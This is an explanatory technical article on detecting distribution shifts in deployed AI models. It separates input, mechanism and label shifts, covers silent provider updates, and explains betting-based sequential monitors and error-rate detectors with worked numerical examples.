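# Separating mechanism shifts from input shifts when monitoring a deployed AI model

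## Input shifts, mechanism shifts and silent updates

A deployed AI model is one that people or other software already depend on, such as a classifier that flags card fraud or a language model behind a company's help desk. Its operators test it before release, but its users and the facts it deals with keep changing afterwards. Change detection, the branch of statistics that deals with this situation, uses monitors that read observations one at a time and raise an alarm when their distribution seems to have changed. Applied directly to an AI model, such a monitor often raises unnecessary alarms, because the model's inputs change constantly and many of those changes require no repair. A narrower group of methods is designed to ignore changes in the inputs and raise an alarm only when the relation between inputs and responses has changed.

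The general argument for monitoring is that testing has limits. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that tests before release take place in controlled settings, and that a generative model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, they list detecting drift (a loose term for change over time) as an open challenge.

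### Three ways for the data to change

Write X for an input and Y for the response to it. Probability theory lets anyone split their joint distribution into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

The first factor, P(X), describes how often each kind of input arrives. The second, P(Y|X), is the mechanism, the possibly random rule that produces a response from an input. If the joint distribution changes, at least one factor has changed.

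*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music streaming service that wants to predict which subscribers will cancel. X is a subscriber's recent listening and Y is whether the subscriber leaves. Suppose people listen less over the summer. Cancellations rise because more subscribers fall into the low-activity group, which has always cancelled more often, but a subscriber with a given level of activity is still as likely to leave as before. This is an input shift, because P(X) has changed but P(Y|X) has not. Suppose instead that a rival launches a cheaper service, and subscribers who listen as much as ever begin to leave. This is a mechanism shift, because P(Y|X) has changed.

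The definition of label shift factors the joint distribution the other way, as P(Y) · P(X|Y). The label frequencies, P(Y), change, while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X|Y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the standard example. A clinic trains a pneumonia predictor on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the predictor flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common, but the X-rays of pneumonia patients look the same as before.

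For any data, the joint distribution P(X,Y) can be factored as either P(Y|X)P(X) or P(X|Y)P(Y). In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) choose between the two according to whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. When the input determines the label, as they believe it does in card fraud, one can hope that P(Y|X) will stay the same. When the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms, P(X|Y) is the better candidate for staying the same.

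Label shift normally also changes P(Y|X), by Bayes' rule. If the true rate of pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5%, the odds of pneumonia for any given X-ray increase about 53-fold, and an image that used to indicate a 1% chance of disease now indicates roughly a 35% chance. A monitor of P(Y|X) will therefore react to label shift.

Researchers use the terms for these shifts inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one published definition of "covariate shift" under which P(Y|X) changes and others under which it must not. *Online Drift Detection with Maximum Concept Discrepancy* (Wan, Liang and Yoon, 2024) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, while many other writers reserve it for a change in how the correct answer depends on the input.

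| Term | What changes | What stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input shift | How often each input occurs | The response given the input | Covariate shift, virtual drift, data drift |
| Mechanism shift | The response given the input | Possibly nothing | Real drift, concept shift, concept drift |
| Label shift | How often each label occurs | The inputs given the label | Prior probability shift, target shift |

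### The model's answer and the correct answer

Y can stand for either the deployed model's output or the correct answer. The two are easy to confuse, but each has its own mechanism.

Suppose a customer asks a shop's help-desk model how long she has to return a pair of shoes. The shop has just cut the period from 60 days to 30, but the model still answers 60. The label mechanism has changed, because the same question now has a different correct answer. The output mechanism, which is how the model turns a question into a reply, has not changed. Now suppose the policy stays at 60 days, but the supplier replaces the model overnight with a cheaper version that answers 14. The customer again gets a wrong answer, but this time the output mechanism has changed and the label mechanism has not.

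An overnight replacement of this kind is a silent update if nobody tells the users. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines the term as a change to a deployed system that materially affects what users see and is not publicly disclosed. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, need not change. A provider can instead change the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's message), the safety classifiers that filter its replies, or the routing that decides which model handles each request. To an outsider who sees only questions and replies, all of these are parts of the output mechanism. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), providers make such changes for safety, to reduce cost or because their infrastructure has changed. The changes are common enough that *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025)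 flagged 37 suspected cases across 29 services.

An operator can monitor the output mechanism with only logged inputs and outputs, which every request produces immediately, but monitoring the label mechanism requires true labels, which are often late or missing. Leest and colleagues describe typical delays: a bank may learn of a fraud only from a later chargeback, a subscription service learns that a customer has left after a period of inactivity, and a lender learns of a default months after the loan. Wan and colleagues cite the shortage of labels as a reason to use only the inputs. But a detector that uses only inputs can find only changes in P(X), and a mechanism can change completely while P(X) stays the same.

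If an operator runs a fixed model on their own machines, the output mechanism changes only when they change it, so the label mechanism is the only one they need to watch. A customer of a hosted language model has to watch both.

### A rising error rate with no change in any mechanism

With labels in hand, the obvious thing to watch is the error rate. It responds to both mechanisms, and unfortunately to the inputs too.

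Say that a model gets 5% of easy inputs wrong and 30% of hard ones. In the first week 80% of the traffic is easy and 20% is hard, so the overall error rate is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

In the second week the traffic is half easy and half hard:

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%.

The error rate has risen by three quarters. This is a pure input shift, because the model handles both easy and hard inputs exactly as it did before and the correct answers haven't changed.

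A mechanism shift could produce the same figure. If traffic had stayed at 80/20 and the error rate on hard inputs had risen from 30% to 67.5%, the overall rate would also have been 17.5%. An input shift can also offset a mechanism shift, leaving the overall rate unchanged. If the error rate on easy inputs doubles from 5% to 10% in a week when all the traffic is easy, the overall rate stays at 10%.

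Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, generalize this arithmetic. They compare the old and new data on a shared mix of inputs, which gives most weight to inputs common in both periods. The total change in error then splits into three parts: the change from the old mix to the shared mix under the old mechanism, the change of mechanism on the shared mix, and the change from the shared mix to the new mix under the new mechanism. In the traffic example, their recommended formula gives a shared mix of about 68% easy and 32% hard inputs, with an error rate of 12.9%. The 7.5-point rise splits into 2.9 points from the first change of mix, zero from the mechanism and 4.6 points from the second change of mix.

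Their motivating example is a model that predicts employment from demographic data. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The nine-point drop could mean that Maryland has more people from groups whose employment is hard to predict, or that people with the same demographics have different chances of being employed in the two states.

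### Invariance

What stayed fixed in the traffic example has a precise statement. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, treat the time of an observation as a random variable T in its own right. In their framework a stream drifts exactly when the data and T are statistically dependent, so that knowing the date helps to predict what an observation will look like. The same idea applied to the mechanism gives invariance:

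P(Y | X = x, T = t) = P(Y | X = x) for every input x and every time t.

In words, the response is independent of time given the input, which statisticians call conditional independence and write as Y ⟂ T | X. In the example, someone who knows only the date should expect more errors in the second week, so errors and time are dependent. But once they know that a request is hard, the date doesn't help them predict an error, because the chance of an error is 30% in both weeks. The same condition applies to the output mechanism, with the model's output in place of Y.

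Whether invariance holds depends on which inputs are chosen. Suppose the operator logs each request's topic but not its difficulty, and the mix of easy and hard requests shifted in the same way within every topic. The error rate given the topic then rises from 10% to 17.5%, so invariance fails even though neither the model nor the correct answers have changed. Cai and colleagues stress that the old and new mechanisms can be compared only on inputs that occur in both periods, a condition called overlap. If a kind of request first appears in the second week, the first week's data cannot show whether the model would have handled it differently before.

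### Why the kind of shift matters

An alarm is useful if the operator can tell from it what to do next, and mechanism shifts and input shifts call for different actions. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) measured the effect of retraining on simulated data streams. On a stream where the rule linking inputs to labels changed halfway through, a model that never adapted averaged 60.4% accuracy, and retraining raised this to 86.2%. On a stream where only the inputs changed, retraining raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6% and used 2,000 new labels, which would cost money in a real deployment. These streams were simple, and a flexible model on messy data might gain more from retraining after an input shift.

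After an input shift, the easier remedy is often to reweight the old labelled data, counting each example more heavily if inputs like it have become more common. This works only if the mechanism hasn't changed. Leest and colleagues used reweighting to estimate their cancellation model's F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, without new labels. When subscribers really had become less active, the estimates were off by 0.01, against 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. Then they simulated a broken database join that recorded zero activity for half of the subscribers. The recorded inputs again showed falling activity, but many of the apparently idle subscribers were active and unlikely to cancel. The remedy in that case is to repair the join. Reweighting gave estimates that were off by 0.16, which was worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change.

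When the output mechanism of a hosted model changes, neither remedy addresses the cause, because the customer does not control the model. The customer can question the supplier, rerun its own tests, or move to another model. The update may even be an improvement on average. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites evidence that newer versions with better overall scores can do worse on particular tasks. The supplier's published documents are unlikely to show whether the model has changed. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model being served is the one in its safety evaluations. An alarm based on the customer's own logs at least gives the customer a date to ask about. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds internal responses to an alarm, including human review, falling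 back to another system, and suspending a single feature.

In the traffic example, users encounter more errors in the second week, but a monitor of invariance would correctly not flag the increase, because it ignores input shifts. An operator who cares about the total number of errors has to track that number separately.

### Change points, false alarms and delay

A change point is the time at which a distribution changes. *Causal Change Point Detection and Localization* (Huang, Peters and Pfister, 2024) starts with the broadest definition, in which time k is a change point if the joint distribution of the inputs X and response Y at k differs from the one at k − 1. It then notes that this can be narrowed to changes in a particular feature, such as the conditional distribution of Y given X. Here we are interested in the narrower kind.

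Most monitors keep a running score of the evidence for a change and raise an alarm when the score first reaches a threshold. An alarm before the change is a false alarm, and the detection delay is the number of observations from the change to the alarm. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both with simulated measurements whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, against random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The rise is too small to see by eye, but a monitor with a threshold of 2 raised an alarm 60 observations after it. A threshold of 1 would have made the monitor react faster but caused a false alarm at observation 112.

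A detector can't minimize both false alarms and detection delay, so designers fix one and then improve the other. They usually fix the average run length, which is the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also describes a stricter alternative, limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm, which often lengthens the delay. In the classical setting, with independent observations and known distributions before and after the change, the best achievable delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds a roughly constant number of observations to the delay, though that number is large when the change is small.

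The false-alarm guarantee of a monitor for mechanism shifts has to hold for every stream in which P(Y|X) stays the same, however much the inputs move. Suppose the operator in the traffic example checks 1,000 labelled requests a week and raises an alarm when more than 15% are wrong. While traffic stays at 80/20, this rule will practically never give a false alarm. In the first week at 50/50, it will give a false alarm about 98% of the time.

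## How a sequential alarm can ignore the inputs when the old mechanism is known

The 15% rule failed because its threshold suited only one mix of easy and hard requests. An operator who knows how the old mechanism responds to each input can avoid this by comparing each response with what was likely for that input. A second problem arises even if the inputs never change, because a monitor checks the data after every observation, while an ordinary statistical test allows for only one check.

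### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Suppose a model outputs "yes" with probability 0.9 on a certain kind of input. An ordinary test at the 5% level counts the yeses among n answers and rejects the hypothesis that the probability is still 0.9 if the count is more than about 1.96 standard deviations from 0.9n. An analyst who fixes n in advance and tests once has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. If she tests after every answer, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. For normally distributed data, the chance of at least one is about 14% after five tests, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000.

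If the testing never stops, the chance of a false alarm reaches 100%. *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014) derives this from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far a running total strays from its expected value. Measured in standard deviations, the distance repeatedly comes close to √(2 log log n), which grows without limit, so it eventually crosses 1.96 or any other fixed threshold. The growth is extremely slow, and the paper quotes the statistician Good's remark that one would have to sample for billions of years to be reasonably sure of reaching three standard deviations. At the 5% level, however, false alarms start within the first hundred tests.

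### Evidence as a gambler's money

Statisticians have a valid alternative based on betting. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and stakes everything they have on each observation in turn. A bet is fair if, when nothing has changed, it returns on average at most 1 unit for each unit staked. After t observations, the gambler's money is the product of the t payoffs per unit staked. If the average return when nothing has changed is exactly 1 for every bet, this product is a test martingale. No strategy can expect a profit from fair bets when nothing has changed, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

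A gambler who suspects that the yes-probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.8 could choose a bet that multiplies the money by 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.889 after a yes and by 0.2/0.1 = 2 after a no. While the probability is still 0.9, the average payoff is

0.9 × 0.889 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.

By Ville's inequality, if all the bets are fair, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches c is at most 1/c. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching c. A stopping rule cannot make fair bets profitable, so the expected amount at the end is still at most 1. If p is the probability that the gambler ends with at least c, the expected amount is at least p × c, so p × c is at most 1. A monitor that raises an alarm when the money reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, no matter how long it runs or how often the operator checks it.

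The same argument works for any e-process, because it only requires the expected value to be at most 1 at any stopping time. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, mention null hypotheses against which no test martingale can grow but some e-process can. For many monitoring problems, a test martingale is enough. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, consider models that give a range of allowed probabilities for the next observation. They prove that for every valid monitor of such a model, some betting monitor raises its alarm at least as early.

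### Betting on the response to each input

To make the monitor ignore the inputs, let the bet depend on the input. Write p0(y|x) for the old mechanism and p1(y|x) for a guess at the new one. After each response y to an input x, the monitor multiplies its evidence by p1(y|x)/p0(y|x). Under the old mechanism, the expected value of this ratio is

Σ p0(y|x) · p1(y|x)/p0(y|x) = Σ p1(y|x) = 1,

where the sums run over all possible responses y. (If p1 allows a response that p0 rules out, the expected value is below 1, which is also fair.)

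P(X) does not appear in this line. The input is already fixed when the model responds, so how it was chosen does not matter. The inputs may drift, repeat, or come from a person who has read every earlier response and is trying to cause a false alarm.

Two conditions remain. The operator must choose p1 before seeing the response, and under the old mechanism the response must depend only on x. A chatbot meets the second condition only if x includes the conversation so far. In Xie's formulation, a language model's response depends on both the prompt and the history of the interaction, and the next prompt may depend on that history too.

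Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections*, applies this fact to a case where somebody already has a candidate for p1. For instance, a laboratory that recalibrates an instrument may expect its readings to shift by a known amount. Choi multiplies p0(y|x) by a weight h(x, y) that expresses the expected change, then divides by a normalizer so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The logarithm of the evidence is then the sum, over the outcomes so far, of the log probability under the corrected model minus the log probability under the old one.

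In Choi's simulations, the outcomes had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the true shift averaged 0.45. With a threshold of 20, the alarm went off within 200 observations in all 5,000 runs, after a median of 16. When nothing had changed, 3.4% of runs gave a false alarm, against a guaranteed maximum of 5%. Choi then let an algorithm choose each input from three options, usually the one that had produced the most evidence so far. The false alarm rate was 3.1%, and the median delay fell to 14. This directly tests the claim about adaptive inputs, although a choice among three inputs is much simpler than real traffic.

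The rates are below 5% because the evidence usually jumps past the threshold rather than landing exactly on it. In a longer run, the evidence averaged 27.7 at the moment of a false alarm, which predicts a rate of 1/27.7, or 3.6%. The observed rate was 3.7%.

### How the inputs affect the delay

Because payoffs multiply, the speed of detection depends on the average logarithm of the payoff. In the yes/no example, after the probability has fallen to 0.8, this is

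0.8 × ln(0.889) + 0.2 × ln(2) ≈ 0.044 nats per query,

where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm. A threshold of 100 is ln(100) ≈ 4.6 nats, so the alarm takes about 4.6/0.044 ≈ 104 queries. This is an average, and the standard deviation is about 75 queries.

The average payoff itself would be a bad guide. Kurečka and colleagues describe a fair bet that returns 1.12 per unit on average after the change but pays nothing on one possible outcome, so the gambler loses everything the first time that outcome occurs.

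Suppose that only a tenth of the traffic is of the affected kind. For all other inputs p1 equals p0, so the ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't change. The average growth falls to 0.0044 nats per query, and the alarm takes about 1,040 queries. If the affected inputs stop arriving altogether, the alarm never sounds. So the delay depends on the inputs, although the bound on false alarms doesn't, and an input shift can hide a mechanism shift. An operator who chooses some of the inputs can shorten the delay, as Choi's algorithm did.

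The delay also depends on the guess p1. If the true new mechanism is q, Choi shows that the expected growth at an input x is

D(q, p0) − D(q, p1),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the second distribution predicts data from the first. The guess does not have to be right, only closer to the truth than p0. The bet designed for a fall to 0.8 gains from any fall below about 0.855. But if the yes-probability rises to 0.95, the same bet loses 0.077 nats per query and will almost certainly miss the change. In Choi's simulations, a guess of half the true shift raised the median delay from 16 to 23. A guess of twice the true shift had zero expected growth, and only 82% of runs raised an alarm, all of them through random fluctuation.

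An operator who doesn't know which way the model will change can split the money, putting half on a fall and half on a rise. The total is still a fair bet. Splitting reduces the money accumulated by at most a factor of 2 compared with betting it all on the correct direction, which delays the alarm by about 16 queries in the yes/no example. Choi's mixture of five possible shifts had a median delay of 19. Estimating the shift from earlier observations is also valid if each estimate is fixed before the next outcome arrives. This method had a median delay of 25.

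How the monitor pools its evidence matters more when there are many kinds of input. Kurečka and colleagues simulated an agent moving along a line of 13 cells while a wind that the model did not include pushed it to the right. A monitor given the true wind needed about 130 steps on average to detect it. One that learned separately for every cell and action needed about 2,100, and one that used the cell's position to learn a common pattern needed about 350. Another monitor used only the probability that the model had assigned to each outcome. It needed about 1,200 steps when the agent usually tried to go left, but it could not detect the wind when the agent chose left and right equally often, because the errors in the two directions cancelled out.

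An alarm is evidence against the old mechanism, p0, but it does not establish that the new mechanism is p1, the alternative the monitor was designed to detect. When Choi took a monitor designed to detect noisier outcomes and ran it on data in which only the average had shifted, it raised an alarm in 97% of runs. An operator who concluded from those alarms that outcomes had become noisier would have been wrong, although the mechanism had changed.

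### CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and e-detectors

A single bet that starts on the first day is slow to detect a change that comes much later. As long as the yes-probability stays at 0.9, the bet against it loses an average of 0.037 nats per query. After 1,000 queries without a change, it has lost about 37 nats, which the monitor must recover before it can reach the threshold. This increases the detection delay from 104 queries to about 930.

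The solution is to start a new bet, with a new unit of money, at every observation. Two classical procedures do this. CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) tracks the most successful of the bets, and Shiryaev–Roberts tracks their total. Neither has to store the individual bets. If L is the latest ratio p1(y|x)/p0(y|x), the updates are

CUSUM: new value = L × max(old value, 1)

Shiryaev–Roberts: new value = L × (old value + 1)

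and both start from 0. Suppose the model answers yes, no, no, so that the ratios are 0.889, 2 and 2. CUSUM goes to 0.889, then 2, then 4. Shiryaev–Roberts goes to 0.889, then 3.78, then 9.56, which is the sum of the bets started at the first answer (3.56), the second (4) and the third (2).

Shin and colleagues generalize both procedures to what they call an e-detector, which replaces the likelihood ratios with any e-processes begun at successive times. The tutorial *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes each e-process as meant to detect a change at one candidate time. When nothing has changed, the e-detector's expected value at any stopping time must be at most the expected stopping time.

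This gives a lower bound on the average run length. Shiryaev–Roberts takes in one new unit of money per observation and the bets are fair, so the expected total at the alarm is no larger than the expected number of observations. The total at the alarm is at least the threshold A, so the average run length is at least A. The CUSUM statistic is never larger than the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic with the same bets, so the bound holds for CUSUM too.

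E-detectors don't need a fully specified p0, as long as the bets are fair under every distribution that counts as "no change". Shin and colleagues applied one to the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, starting in 2010. Their null hypothesis was only that the average margin was −1 or worse and that no margin exceeded 80 points. They set the threshold at 1,000, which guarantees an average of more than ten regular seasons before a false alarm. The detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned.

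### What a threshold of 100 guarantees

With a threshold of 100, a single bet has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The same threshold on an e-detector such as Shiryaev–Roberts guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 100 queries, which may be a few minutes of traffic.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* describes an intermediate design that starts a new bet at every observation but gives each a smaller stake than the last, so that the stakes never add up to more than 1 unit. Ville's inequality then applies to the bets' total wealth. But a late change has to be detected by bets with small stakes, which adds a delay roughly proportional to the logarithm of the time of the change.

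| Monitor with a threshold of 100 | Guarantee when nothing has changed | Approximate delay for a change after 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| One bet from the start | At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 930 queries |
| New bets with shrinking stakes | At most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 360 queries or fewer |
| New bets with equal stakes (Shiryaev–Roberts) | At least 100 queries on average before a false alarm | 104 queries or fewer |

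In practice, an operator who uses equal stakes will choose a much higher threshold. According to the same paper, an e-detector with threshold A has at most an m/A chance of a false alarm in its first m observations. An operator who receives 10,000 queries a month and wants at most a 1% chance of a false alarm in the first month can set A to 1,000,000. The log of this threshold is 13.8 nats, so the delay in the yes/no example is about 311 queries, only three times the delay at a threshold of 100.

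CUSUM users often simulate the old mechanism to find a lower threshold with the same average run length. This is risky here because the simulation must assume a mix of inputs, and the tuned threshold may fail when that mix changes. When the data before the change are not stationary, Shin and colleagues recommend keeping the threshold at A and using Shiryaev–Roberts.

An input shift alone can trigger a Shiryaev–Roberts alarm. When p0 and p1 agree on a query, the ratio is 1, so the update adds 1 to the total. If all the traffic moves to such queries, the total will reach 100 and trigger the alarm within 100 queries, although no response has provided any evidence. This doesn't violate the average run length bound, but the operator can prevent such alarms by adding the 1 only when p0 and p1 differ on the input. The bound still holds, because the operator decides this before seeing the response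 and never adds more than 1 per query.

### When the old mechanism is really known

All of this assumes that p0(y|x) is known for every input that might arrive. The clearest case is a company that runs a language model itself and has kept an exact copy of the old version, including its instructions and sampling settings. If the company can read the copy's full output probabilities, it can compute how likely the old version was to produce each live reply by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens. Nobody has a copy of the label mechanism, and a customer of a hosted model usually has neither a copy of the model nor its full output probabilities.

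Even a retained copy may not reproduce the old model's outputs exactly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* lists GPU selection, versions of the CUDA software that runs on the GPUs, compiler optimizations and routing errors among the things that can alter a model's output. The problem is worst for a model that always picks the most probable token. Its p0 is 1 for a single reply and 0 for every other, so a rounding error that changes one token can make the ratio infinite and trigger an immediate alarm.

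If the copy provides only sampled replies, dividing by an estimate of p0(y|x) from many samples is unsafe even when the estimate is right on average. Choi proves the corresponding result for the normalizer. If the true value is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average of 1 divided by the estimate is 1.33, so a bet that should return 1 unit on average returns 1.33. Dividing by a guaranteed upper bound is safe but slows the growth of evidence.

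A better use of the samples is to send each live input to the copy as well and bet on the difference between the two answers. If nothing has changed, the live model is as likely to be the only one to answer no as the copy is, whatever the input. So a bet is fair if it multiplies the evidence by 1.38 when only the live model answers no, multiplies it by 0.62 when only the copy does, and leaves it unchanged when the answers match. After the fall from 0.9 to 0.8, the evidence reaches 100 in about 233 queries, compared with 104 when the probabilities are known.

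Without a copy, the operator has to estimate p0 from old data, and the protection against input shifts can disappear. Suppose the estimated yes-probability is 0.9 for all inputs, but the true probability has always been 0.8 for one rare kind. While these inputs make up 1% of the traffic, the bet's losses on the other 99% keep the evidence low. If an input shift makes them all of the traffic, the monitor will raise an alarm after about 104 queries, as if the mechanism had changed.

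Choi simulated a similar error, in which the true mechanism was constant but the fitted model's variance was too small by a factor of 1.8. The monitor for increased noise raised a false alarm in 99.7% of runs. In a companion paper on label shift, *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026), Choi therefore distinguishes the hypothesis that the fitted model is right from the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The method controls false alarms under the first hypothesis, but generally controls them under the second only if the fitted model is accurate. Kurečka and colleagues call monitoring a single learned model uninformative, because the model is almost certainly wrong somewhere and an alarm is therefore justified from the start.

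An operator who doesn't know the old mechanism exactly can bet against a range of models at once. If the operator is confident only that the old yes-probability was between 0.85 and 0.95, the bet has to be fair for every value in that range. The best such bet for detecting a fall to 0.8 uses the nearest value, 0.85, as p0. It grows by 0.009 nats per query and takes about 510 queries to reach 100, five times as many as with exact knowledge. A change that stays within the range, such as a fall from 0.9 to 0.86, will go undetected. The range must also be right for every kind of input, including rare ones.

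*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the unknown old distribution with a calibration set of old examples. Its bound on the average run length is exact only in the limit of a very large calibration set, although 30 examples were enough in its experiments. Its null hypothesis is that the whole distribution stays the same, so the monitor is meant to react to input shifts as well. A monitor that ignored input shifts would need the old examples to overlap with the inputs arriving now.

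## Alarms on error rates and losses

The most common monitors avoid having to estimate the old mechanism by tracking how often the model is wrong or what its inputs look like. For language-model applications, the most common practice, according to Zhou and colleagues, is to score the system's outputs, often with a second language model as the judge.

### Monitoring a stream of errors

When labels arrive soon after each prediction, the operator can record a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one. *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) introduced a simple monitor for this stream, now known as DDM. After n examples, DDM computes the error rate so far, p, and its standard error, s = √(p(1 − p)/n). It stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest as p_min and s_min. It issues a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2 s_min. When p + s reaches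 p_min + 3 s_min, it declares a drift and trains a new model on the examples since the warning.

In one of their tests, a point's label depended on which side of a sine curve it lay, and the two labels swapped after 1,000 examples. This is a pure mechanism shift. A neural network that kept learning from all the data finished with an error rate of 48.9%, against 1.9% with DDM.

*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent errors, splits it at many points, and compares the average error before and after each split. If two averages differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change, so the operator doesn't have to guess its length. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, keeps a running sum of the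 difference between each new error value and the average so far, minus a small allowance. It raises an alarm when the sum rises far enough above its lowest point.

All three methods discard the inputs, so they cannot distinguish the causes of a rise in the error rate. In the earlier traffic example, the move from an 80/20 to a 50/50 mix raises the error rate from 10% to 17.5%. If DDM has processed 1,000 requests before the move, p_min is 10% and s_min is 0.95 percentage points, and DDM signals drift about 355 requests after the move. A mechanism shift that caused the same rise would trigger the alarm at the same point.

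Some researchers accept this by definition. *Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling* uses "concept drift" for any change in the prediction loss, whatever caused it.

### Monitoring only the inputs

If labels are late or missing, an operator can compare recent inputs with a reference set. The simplest way is to run a separate test on each input feature. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) describes more general methods for images and text. One is the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two samples based on how similar their members are to one another. Another is a domain classifier, a model trained to tell reference inputs from recent ones. If it does better than chance on inputs it was not trained on, the two distributions must differ.

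None of these methods can detect a pure mechanism shift. In the sine-curve test, the label swap would not change an input-only monitor's chance of raising an alarm, however much data it collected.

Input-only monitors react to harmless input shifts. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a model that classifies animal photographs. A batch taken at night never looks like a reference set that includes daytime pictures, so a strict test raises an alarm every night. Using labels to monitor accuracy would not solve this, because the model's accuracy may also vary predictably with the light. Cobb and Van Looveren propose that the operator name a context variable, such as the time of day, and that the monitor react only to differences that the context does not explain.

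An operator can detect a change in the labels from the inputs alone by making a strong assumption. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. In the pneumonia clinic, a change in the mix of X-rays would then have to come from a change in how common pneumonia is. If the clinic had replaced its X-ray machine, the assumption would be false and the inference invalid.

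### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should sound only when performance has become significantly worse. A loss is a score for how bad a single prediction is, and their method works with any loss that has a fixed minimum and maximum. The risk is the expected loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate.

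The operator first chooses a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points. The monitor then needs two numbers:

- an upper confidence bound on the original risk, computed once from labelled data that the model was not trained on;
- a lower confidence bound on the current risk, updated as new labels arrive.

An alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. The lower bound must be time-uniform, meaning it has only a small chance of ever exceeding the true risk, however often the operator checks.

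Betting provides such a bound. For any candidate risk m, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the true risk is higher. Each of the model's losses z multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + λ(z − m), where λ sets the size of the bet. If the true risk is m or less, the gambler cannot expect a profit, and by Ville's inequality the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The monitor therefore rules out m once the money reaches $20. The lower bound is the smallest m not yet ruled out. This version assumes that the current risk is constant. For a risk that keeps changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different time-uniform bound, on the average risk since monitoring began.

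A false alarm can occur only if one of the two bounds is wrong, so its probability is at most the sum of their error probabilities. The guarantee requires independent examples and a bounded loss, but it holds for any kind of shift.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on handwritten digits that they had distorted in several ways, with a tolerance of 10 points. Only one distortion, shifting the digits' position in the image, consistently triggered the alarm, although it was arguably the mildest to a human eye. In a second test, they added three levels of artificial fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. The open-source library MAPIE now includes the method.

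Averaging since the start of monitoring can make the alarm very slow. Suppose the original error rate was 10% and its upper bound is 12.5%, roughly the precision Podkopaev and Ramdas obtained from 1,000 labelled examples. With a tolerance of 2 points, the lower bound on the average error rate since the start has to pass 14.5%. If the traffic changes from 80/20 to 50/50 after 10,000 requests, raising the current error rate to 17.5%, the average reaches 14.5% only after another 15,000 requests, and the lower bound reaches it later still. With a tolerance of 5 points, the threshold would be 17.5%, which the average would never reach.

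One remedy is to start a new test at every observation, as e-detectors do, but this gives a weaker false-alarm guarantee. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also treats harmful shift as a change-point problem, and its method's expected detection delay shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, bet directly against the hypothesis that the risk has stayed below a fixed limit at every moment. The monitor's worst-case delay still grows with the length of the period before the change, so they use only a window of recent losses to respond faster. On streams of images with a rising share of outliers, comparing the running average with the limit caused many false alarms. The betting monitor kept false alarms under control but took longer to react.

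### Estimating harm without labels

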